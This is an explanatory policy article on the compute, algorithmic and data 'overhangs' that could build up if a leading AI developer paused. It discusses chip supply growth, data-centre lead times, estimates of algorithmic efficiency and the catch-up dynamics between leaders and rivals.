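# Overhangs created when a leading AI developer pauses

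## What is an overhang, and how could a leader's pause create one?

In debates about AI policy, an overhang is a stock of unused inputs that would let a developer quickly raise the capabilities of its models once it chose to and the rules allowed it. The term usually comes up when someone proposes that a leading company slow down. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops training new models for a year so that its staff can work on safety. Meanwhile, chip factories keep producing, researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods, and the developer's customers keep generating usage records for the models it already sells. By the end of the year, the developer has much more to work with than at the start. Critics of such pauses worry that the rival will have caught up by then, and that progress after the restart will be faster and more dangerous than if nobody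 had stopped.

A pause here is a period in which a developer stops advancing its most capable models. In the example, the developer halts training and the research that leads up to it but keeps selling its existing models, and chipmakers keep building chips. A company could instead keep training and only withhold new models from the public. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that such a company would still learn from its training runs how to build stronger models.

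### Compute, algorithms and data

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that splits its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research covers training stronger models and running experiments that lead to better methods, or algorithms. Data includes text, images, records of how customers use a model, and task environments in which a model can practise, such as a software project with automatic tests.

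Any of these inputs can accumulate unused. A compute overhang consists of chips that nobody yet uses to advance capabilities. An algorithmic overhang consists of methods that researchers know, or could easily find, but have not yet applied at full scale. A data overhang consists of training data, task environments or usage records that a developer has collected but not yet trained on.

An overhang formed without a pause in the years before ChatGPT. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were then making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of digital text already existed. Once language models became useful, developers could draw on both. By the same account, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

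The "unused" chips in a compute overhang may be busy with other work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies slow down by moving chips from capability research to other uses. Their example company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent, while the share of chips standing idle stays at 7 per cent. The reallocated chips still count towards a compute overhang because the company could move them back.

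A raw lead is how many months ago the leader had the capabilities that the follower has now. Gan cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the leading country's raw lead over its closest rival at four to eight months. The same group estimates that the catch-up time, which is how long the rival would need to reach a leader that had stopped, is about a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers one reason why the catch-up time is longer than the raw lead. It compares the follower to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, who loses that shelter when the leader stops.

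The speed of later progress matters most during the takeoff, the period from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond human experts. The AI Futures Project expects the takeoff to last about 18 months at full speed. AI models would do much of the research in that period, and they run on the same chips that a pause leaves unused.

### How the term changed its meaning

People spoke of overhangs before anyone was seriously proposing to pause AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), asked how long a machine of human-level intelligence would take to become radically more intelligent. As the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* sets out, he expressed the rate of improvement as a ratio:

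rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Bostrom thought hardware might keep recalcitrance low, since a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. Existing text might also keep it low, since a capable system could read the whole internet quickly.

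In the more detailed scenario of *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the journal *Think*, computing power keeps getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. When someone finally finds them, copies of the new AI can spread across so much cheap hardware that AIs soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software for them arrives. Many later writers started from this definition. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is costly to run and remains rare.

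A participant in the reading group doubted that any such reserve would be left. Buying more computers and reading the internet don't require human-level intelligence, so a project would probably have done both before reaching that level. This is a good objection when developers use whatever inputs they can get, but it is weaker when a developer pauses and deliberately leaves available inputs unused.

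Some people who worried about AI concluded from the older idea that development should go as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's hardware and no backlog could form. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* recounts this reasoning, which it opposes, and adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took it up in 2023. By then the discussion had moved to limits on training. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), illustrated the newer worry with an imaginary worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware improves throughout the ban, so developers can then train with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise rapidly until they are back on their earlier trend.

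The older meaning concerns chips for running a finished system, while Heninger's concerns chips for training the next one. The two are connected because training a system takes many more chips than running a single copy of it. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI used about 10,000 graphics chips to train GPT-4, its 2023 model, and that about eight could run it. A developer that finishes a large training run after a pause therefore also has enough chips to run a great many copies of the new system.

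People use the term "overhang" loosely. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* reserves it for cases where new algorithms exploit existing hardware far more efficiently than the old ones did. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman reports that friends gave him different definitions of "hardware overhang". The most common was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considered this useless, since very little hardware would be sufficient with arbitrarily good methods. If the term needed a fixed meaning, he preferred the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That meaning is the one that matters for a pause, and it can be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. Companies also use "capability overhang" for something different, the gap between what models can do and how people use them. The National's *An AI slowdown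 could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) describes this gap among businesses.

### Two simple models of progress after a pause

Whether unused inputs lead to faster progress depends on what a developer can do with them when it restarts. Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. In the catch-up model, an underlying curve of possible progress rises whether or not a given developer is training, and the developer returns to that curve as soon as its pause ends. In the delay model, progress resumes at its old rate, so a 12-month pause leaves the developer permanently 12 months behind where it would have been.

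The table applies both models to the leader with a six-month raw lead. It measures capability in months of ordinary progress from the leader's position when the pause began. For simplicity, the rival keeps progressing at the old pace.

| Months since the pause began | Leader without a pause | Leader, catch-up model | Leader, delay model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
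| 12, just before the restart | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 12, just after the restart | 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 18 |

The last column would be different for a slower rival. A rival that took 12 months to catch up would only just have done so when the leader restarted.

Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere between the models but did not claim to know where. He gave reasons to doubt that progress would fully return to the old curve. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 arithmetic operations will go better for a laboratory that completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Progress also leads to more progress, because better models speed up research, earn revenue, attract investors and staff, and generate data. A developer that pauses forgoes some of these benefits.

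Gan's model illustrates what a middle case could look like. Capability grows at the rate φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where F is the capability of the current model, φ(F) is its usefulness for research, K is the laboratory's compute, and x is the share of that compute used for capability research. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed of research. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months. A laboratory that pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff therefore returns with four times the compute and starts the takeoff at twice the speed it would have without the pause. The takeoff then takes about 11 months instead of 18 and ends about five months later than it would have without the pause. The laboratory makes up roughly seven of the 12 months through a faster takeoff, without a sudden jump. This result assumes that compute grows at its full rate during the pause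 and that the laboratory can use all of it at once, and both assumptions favour catching up.

### Losing the lead and speeding up later

People who object to a leader's pause often conflate two harms. The leader may lose its lead, which could let a less careful developer set the pace. Later progress may also be faster, which, as Heninger notes, would give safety researchers less time with the most capable models and society less time to adjust to each new level. Stein-Perlman treats the loss of lead time as a separate harm of restricting training, and uses "overhang" only for the possibility of a rapid rise afterwards.

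For a single developer, the two harms trade off. In the catch-up model, the leader falls behind for six months, then regains its whole lead by making a year's progress in one jump. In the delay model, it never regains the lost ground, but its progress after the pause is no faster than before. Between these extremes, it suffers some of each harm, and the months it makes up and the months it stays behind add up to the length of the pause. An objector can reasonably fear either harm, but cannot count the same 12 months in full toward both.

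The harms can still make each other worse. Stein-Perlman argues that a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if progress can largely return to the old curve and either the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it. A company that paused by its own choice can restart as gradually as it likes. But if a rival has caught up during the pause, the company has a strong reason to use everything it has saved up all at once.

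### Who holds the unused stock

When only the leader pauses, most of the unused compute belongs to the leader, because its rivals keep training with the chips they have. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a laboratory's installed compute as growing whatever the laboratory does, so a laboratory that pauses reaches every later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. This reserve helps the leader against its rivals.

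The size of the reserve depends on who pauses. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at nine to one. Either ratio implies that if all the leading American developers paused, most of the unused chips would be in American hands. A single American company that pauses alone cannot rely on this advantage, because its nearest competitors may be other American companies with large data centres of their own.

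When every developer pauses, they all still accumulate resources such as chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that a leader and a follower both observe. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the stopped leader. After both sides have kept the agreement for 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months. Neither side's models have improved, but the follower now has more chips it could use to close the gap if it breaks the agreement.

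A rival that never stopped has no such reserve. During the leader's pause, the rival closes the gap as fast as its own chips, methods and data permit, perhaps more slowly than before because it has less new work to copy. To catch up abruptly, it would need something it couldn't use before. It might steal the leader's model, hire people who know an unpublished method, or get access to more chips. Parrack considers the case where American export controls fail while the United States is slowing down. A leader could also unintentionally help a rival get chips by cancelling its own orders, which would free the manufacturer to supply the rival instead.

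## How much compute builds up during a pause, and how quickly can it be used?

At the growth rates of late 2026, the world would have about 2.5 times as much AI compute at the end of a 12-month pause as at the start. Part of that increase would be in the leader's own data centres, but the leader could not immediately use all of its share to build a stronger model.

### What 3, 12 and 36 months would add

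Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates how many AI chips exist and who uses them. It counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power on paper. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled during that year. Growth may be slowing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the whole stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

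Higher spending and better chips both contribute to the growth in new compute. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the steady growth rate at about 70 per cent a year. Epoch AI also estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more computing power every year. Together, the two annual rates imply that new compute grows roughly 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the measured growth.

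The table shows how much each quantity would grow during a pause if its recent rate held. The row for the largest data centre uses Epoch AI's finding that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute | 2.5× | 1.26× | 2.5× | 16× |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | 1.35× | 3.3× | 35× |
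| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.10× | 1.49× | 3.3× |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies | 1.7× | 1.14× | 1.7× | 4.9× |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 5× | 1.5× | 5× | 125× |

A three-month pause adds little compute, and nearly all of it was on order before the pause began. Epoch estimates that one or two quarters pass between the sale of a chip and its first use. Chips also improve unevenly. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a short pause could coincide with a large improvement or with none.

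The 36-month column is simple extrapolation, and at least one row is hard to believe. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site by computing power, has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Thirty-five times that would be 53 million, more than twice all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Known construction plans also fall short of the trend. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about two and a half times the current record, but the trend implies a fourfold increase by then.

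Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips because developers also train for longer and give training a larger share of their chips. A leader that resumed after a year could therefore return to the trend in training compute without having five times as many chips. *Trends in AI* and the sales figures measure computing power in arithmetic operations, which may understate what the chips can do for customers and for AI research agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

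### Would the chips keep coming?

Most data centres already planned would still go ahead during a pause of a year or so, because large ones take about two years to build and companies order well ahead. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent company Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Those sums cover more than AI chips, and Alphabet could renegotiate some of the contracts, but they show how far ahead the spending extends.

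A single leader also accounts for a modest part of the demand for compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. If OpenAI devoted 64 per cent of its compute to capability research, as Larsen and Dean's example company does before its slowdown, ending all of it would free 6 to 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world adds that much in about a month.

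This share could rise quickly. In an illustration by Epoch, two leading developers start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the world total. Within five years they use about 80 per cent. A pause by either of them would then reduce chip demand far more than it would now.

The leader's income is harder to predict. The leader can keep selling its existing models, and demand has been strong. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But as the leader's models age, customers may move to a rival's newer ones. The leader would then have less money for its next round of compute, and its rivals might have more.

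Investors could also lose confidence in the whole industry. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Companies in that position need lenders and shareholders who expect AI to keep improving. An August article listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. But Anthropic was growing extremely fast, so its case is weak evidence of how investors would treat a company that had paused.

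Compute would accumulate even if spending stopped growing. Since the world's stock tripled in 2025, buyers must have acquired about two-thirds of it that year. If they kept spending the same amount each year and chips kept improving by 49 per cent annually, the stock would double in 12 months and grow nearly sixfold in 36. If they halved their spending, it would still grow by half in 12 months and more than triple in 36. These figures ignore the retirement of old chips, and a long slump would probably slow the improvement of new ones. Still, they suggest that a pause would have to cause a severe and lasting collapse in investment to prevent an overhang.

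People who debate pauses disagree about whether a chip shortage makes a later jump more or less likely. Some argue that it makes a jump less likely, because developers who are already short of chips have no idle stock to draw on, and manufacturers that expand cautiously during a boom will expand even more cautiously once their largest customers pause. Others argue that it makes a jump more likely, because buyers already want more chips than factories can make. If a leader cancels its orders, other buyers take those chips and the factories keep producing as before.

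For a leader that pauses alone for a year, the second argument is more convincing. Supply was tight in the spring of 2026, when Epoch reported that the price of renting AI chips had risen by around 30 per cent that year, so other buyers would probably have taken whatever one developer gave up. The first argument is stronger if the pause is longer or includes more developers. Manufacturers decide years in advance whether to build a factory, so weak demand in the first year of a pause would mostly reduce the supply of chips in its third year and later.

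### What the leader's chips do in the meantime

A leader that stops capability research has to decide what to do with the chips it used for that research. Leaving them idle keeps them available for immediate use, but it is expensive. Compute is AI companies' largest expense, and idle chips lose much of their value without earning anything. Performance per dollar is growing by 49 per cent a year, so a buyer who waits a year pays about a third less for the same computing power.

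Safety research is a better use of the chips if the pause is meant to make AI safer, and it should be almost as easy to reverse. The developer controls both kinds of work and can run them in the same data centres. It could probably switch the chips back within days, although its researchers would need longer to prepare a large training run. Easy switching helps a leader that wants to respond to a rival, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to be sure the pause is still in force.

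Chips used to serve customers earn money, and moving them back to research is also technically quick. Epoch AI, in an article on lead times, notes that Google Cloud lets customers reserve chips with between six hours' and three days' notice. Commercially, the move would take longer, because the developer would have to turn customers away, raise prices or limit their use of its models. It could avoid this by giving newly delivered chips to research instead. Larsen and Dean's example company moves 45 per cent of its compute out of capability research. If its stock then grew 2.5-fold a year, new deliveries alone would restore its original amount of research compute in about five months.

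The leader could also rent its chips to a rival. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, which also develops leading models, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. xAI was not pausing, but the deal shows that a developer will rent an entire large site to a direct competitor if the price is high enough. This is the worst option for a leader that wants to keep its lead, because the rival can train on the chips and the leader may not get them back until the contract ends. Such contracts can be long. Microsoft has secured capacity from the cloud company Nebius into the 2030s in a deal worth almost $20 billion, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

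Some leaders would not have this choice, since they don't own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. The five largest cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A leader that rents keeps a reserve only while it keeps paying for it. If it lets its contracts lapse to save money, the owner can offer the same chips to a rival.

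### Why spare chips do not become a stronger model at once

In a 2023 post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman proposed a test question: if a developer did a training run of 10^28 FLOP now, how much weaker would the model be than one from an equally large run a few years later? A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. That run would be about 20 times as large as the largest one Epoch AI lists, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4. Developers have disclosed little about their recent runs, so some may have been larger than Grok 4's.

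If the early model would be almost as good as the later one, chips are the main thing holding developers back, and a leader with a large reserve of them could jump ahead as soon as it restarted. If the early model would be much weaker, the later run benefits from better methods, data and experience, and a leader would gain much less from its reserve unless it could obtain those too.

The chips for such a run now exist. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast but imprecise format, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Large training runs achieve only part of that speed, and estimates commonly assume 30 per cent. At that rate, all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, around 100,000 H100 equivalents, would have needed more than five years to perform 10^28 FLOP. Colossus 2 would need a little over four months, and Hyperion, at its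 planned size, less than two. These times roughly double with the more precise 16-bit arithmetic. Even a leader with plenty of spare chips would therefore wait months after a pause for its first very large model.

It would also have to know how to use them. Developers gain experience from each smaller run, and Stein-Perlman points out that some improvements in method only show up or pay off at larger scales. A developer that goes straight to a much larger run risks discovering an expensive mistake halfway through. After a 12-month pause, the trend in training compute would be five times higher than when the leader stopped, which is a manageable step. After 36 months, it would be 125 times higher, and the leader would have missed two tenfold steps.

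Extra chips would let staff gain some of this experience faster, though. On Hyperion at its planned size, a practice run of 10^27 FLOP would take five to ten days. The staff would need longer to understand the results and fix what went wrong, but they wouldn't have to spend a year on each step as they did before the pause. A lack of experience is more likely to delay a jump by some months than to prevent it. The same chips can also run many copies of existing models to help with the research, which is one way extra compute could shorten the takeoff.

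Location is another obstacle. A developer may have millions of chips spread across many sites, but a large training run works best on chips with fast connections between them. Putting them in one place requires a new building, a power supply and a network. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for very large sites. Money does not always speed this up. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered data-centre capacity late.

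Epoch's article on lead times estimates how the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model grows with the size of the investment. It focuses on whichever part of the work takes longest.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | None |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
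| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. At the growth rate of the time, a developer such as OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030; with longer lead times, Epoch expected this around 2035. Epoch acknowledges that each tenfold increase might add only four months; xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch also assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. So far, longer lead times have not slowed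 the leading developers much, though they may at larger scales.

Raising the money also takes time. Epoch expects investors to increase their commitments about tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each new step. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. A leading developer that had just ended a long pause would have no recent model to show investors and might have to finance a smaller one first.

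Lead times and cautious investors would hold back a leader much more if it had stopped buying chips and building data centres during its pause than if it had stopped only research and training. In the second case, construction would have continued, and a 24-month pause would cover most or all of the time needed to build a very large data centre. The data centre would be ready when the leader restarted, and income from existing customers might already have paid for part of it. A pause in research and training therefore leaves a large compute overhang unless it also limits chip building.

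## What happens to algorithms and data while the leader stands still?

Chips that accumulate during a pause are more useful if developers also find better ways to use them. How much the leader's own methods improve depends on how much of its work it stops. It might halt only its largest training runs and continue smaller experiments, or stop all research on capabilities.

### How fast algorithms improve

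Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by the training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If one model takes 10^25 operations to train and another matches it a year later with 10^24, efficiency has risen tenfold. The measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, since both reduce the compute needed.

For years, the standard estimate was a threefold gain per year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

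C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. The estimate of b's growth comes from how quickly it rose among leading models. When b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With the central values of 0.297 a year for Δb and 0.168 for k, the compute needed falls about sixfold each year.

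This figure is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of four models each. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain, and the LLaMA 3.1 family implies a twentyfold one.

By the same method, better algorithms and data would raise the score by about 0.3 points a year even if training compute stayed constant. The best models' scores actually rose by 0.55 points a year. A leader that halted its largest runs but otherwise kept up with the field might therefore accumulate a little over half of a normal year's progress each year. Using Ho and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 0.5 points, the share would be between about a fifth and nine-tenths.

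*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls once a model has reached it. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the AI safety institute MIRI, took a series of capability levels and traced the models that reached each one with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave almost 60-fold. Unlike Ho and colleagues' main estimate, these figures include gains from distillation.

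Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Epoch AI benchmark paper, considered the method unreliable. Its results for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. He also suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, explained the high figures. Without them, Scher still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and his own forecast implied a 13-fold gain in the year to September 2026.

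The table includes a further judgement, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that also accounts for post-training, the later stages in which a model practises tasks and learns to follow instructions.

| Estimate | Progress measured | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the highest scores, without distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
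| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms and data | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training, by the author's judgement | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Catch-up to a level already reached, by overall judgement | 20× | 2–200× |

The lower figures are the better guide to how much algorithmic progress a leader could accumulate during a pause, because they describe progress among the best models. Scher's figure describes how much less training compute a rival would need to reproduce the leader's last model. At 20-fold a year, a rival could match that model after 12 months with a twentieth of the compute.

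### Which research continues without large training runs

If a developer halted only its final training runs, most of its research compute would stay in use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its products and the rest to experiments. Chinese companies seem to have divided their compute similarly. Some of these experiments are large, so a pause that also covered them would stop more of the research.

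Small experiments can reveal some algorithmic improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a shrunken version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in which three now-standard techniques together made training about 3.5 times as efficient.

Other methods are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with compute. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became important only when models grew much larger.

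Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that methods that help more at larger scale may explain most of the measured progress. They trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and of the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of training compute gave it a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text added a factor of 3.7. The total efficiency gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute, but less than 100-fold at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88 per cent of the larger figure.

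*Algorithmic progress in language models* had treated scale-dependent gains as negligible because statistical models that included them fitted the data little better. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence because they ran experiments, but Epoch AI notes that they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. They also leave out post-training.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the progress that researchers attribute to new algorithms came from running known ones with more compute. They illustrate this with modern transformers trained on growing budgets, whose efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year but whose advantage over a plainer transformer stays at twofold. A leader that kept its training budget constant would therefore accumulate less algorithmic progress than the yearly estimates suggest. It would make up the difference when it restarted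 with more chips, but that gain is already part of the compute overhang, so counting it as algorithmic progress too would count it twice.

Researchers may also need a lot of compute to discover scale-dependent methods, some of which could look harmful in small tests. Other methods look good in small tests but fail at large scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that this happens to many ideas.

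The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this is much of an obstacle. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. The disagreement matters little for a leader that halts only its largest runs, because it would still have the chips for experiments of that size. It would keep finding promising methods but couldn't be sure they worked until it tried them at full scale, and some would probably fail.

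Developers would also keep making their existing models cheaper to run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists this as a weakness of even a strict pause, in which companies may use their compute only to serve customers. The efficiency gains would lower the leader's costs immediately and, after the restart, let it run more AI research agents on the same chips.

A leader that stopped all capability research would still benefit from what others published. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that unused methods could also build up during an international pause if companies published methods they were not yet allowed to use. Safety research can also improve capabilities. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 per cent of compute for safety research advances capabilities as much as using 5 per cent for capability research. This is a guess,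 but if it is roughly right, a leader doing a great deal of safety work would probably return with better methods than it had when it stopped.

### What developers with fewer chips have achieved

Chinese developers provide the best real-world evidence of how far algorithms can advance when compute is scarce. One of them, DeepSeek, trained its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100 for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's success to better algorithms. The company used a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text, along with memory-saving attention and less precise arithmetic. The most valuable of these methods work best at large scale, so DeepSeek still needed substantial compute to benefit from them.

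By September 2025, DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. In their exchange about catch-up, Shah and Scher both treated V3.2-Exp as one of the most efficient models at its level of capability.

A shortage of chips doesn't stop algorithmic progress. A leader that halted only its largest runs would have far more compute for research than DeepSeek had, so it should be able to make progress too. But the Chinese results are weaker evidence of how well a rival could do without a leader to learn from. Estimates of training compute usually count only the compute used to train the model itself, not earlier experiments or the compute that went into any stronger model whose outputs the developer trained on.

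Chinese companies have also had access to more chips than export rules would suggest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on advanced American chips banned from sale to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres.

### Data that a paused leader can store

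Better data may account for much of the progress that researchers call algorithmic. Epoch AI points out that if training efficiency rose tenfold per year, training DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as training GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Developers' move from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic data may be part of the explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data.

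Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates. For example, a developer might have its model attempt a programming task a hundred times, run automatic tests on each attempt, and save the ones that pass to train on later. This requires running a model but not training one, so a pause that covers only training doesn't prevent it. The developer can also build new task environments and save its customers' requests and corrections.

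The AI Futures Project says the other big weakness of its strict pause is that a company could generate data early and train on it after the pause.

Companies could also use their customers to get around limits on research compute. An outside firm could pay to use the model, have it produce solutions to a large set of tasks, grade them, and send the best ones back. A company could also keep the logs of its ordinary customers. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or other records from serving customers. Auditors and whistleblowers would help enforce this. A company that paused voluntarily would have to impose such limits on itself, even though the data would help it recover its lead.

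Some of this data would lose value during a long pause. Synthetic data reflects the abilities of the model that produced it, so it may be of little use to a much stronger successor. Task environments should stay useful longer, because a new model can make its own attempts in them until it masters the tasks. Usage records show what customers want, but mostly for tasks they already trusted the old model to do.

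It is unclear how much a stockpile of data would speed up progress after the restart. Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who expect a lack of high-quality data to hold back capabilities, and others who think better algorithms will keep reducing how much data models need. A stockpile would lead to a larger jump if the first group is right, though the leader would still need time and compute to train on it.

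### What rivals lose when the leader stops

The AI Futures Project argues that an American pause would also slow down Chinese companies. It believes much of China's progress comes from distilling leading American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so a pause would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and weaker models and algorithms to steal.

Distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. If the leader keeps selling its existing models during the pause, rivals can keep distilling them. But distillation mostly transfers abilities the stronger model already has, so rivals will gain less and less as they approach the leader's level.

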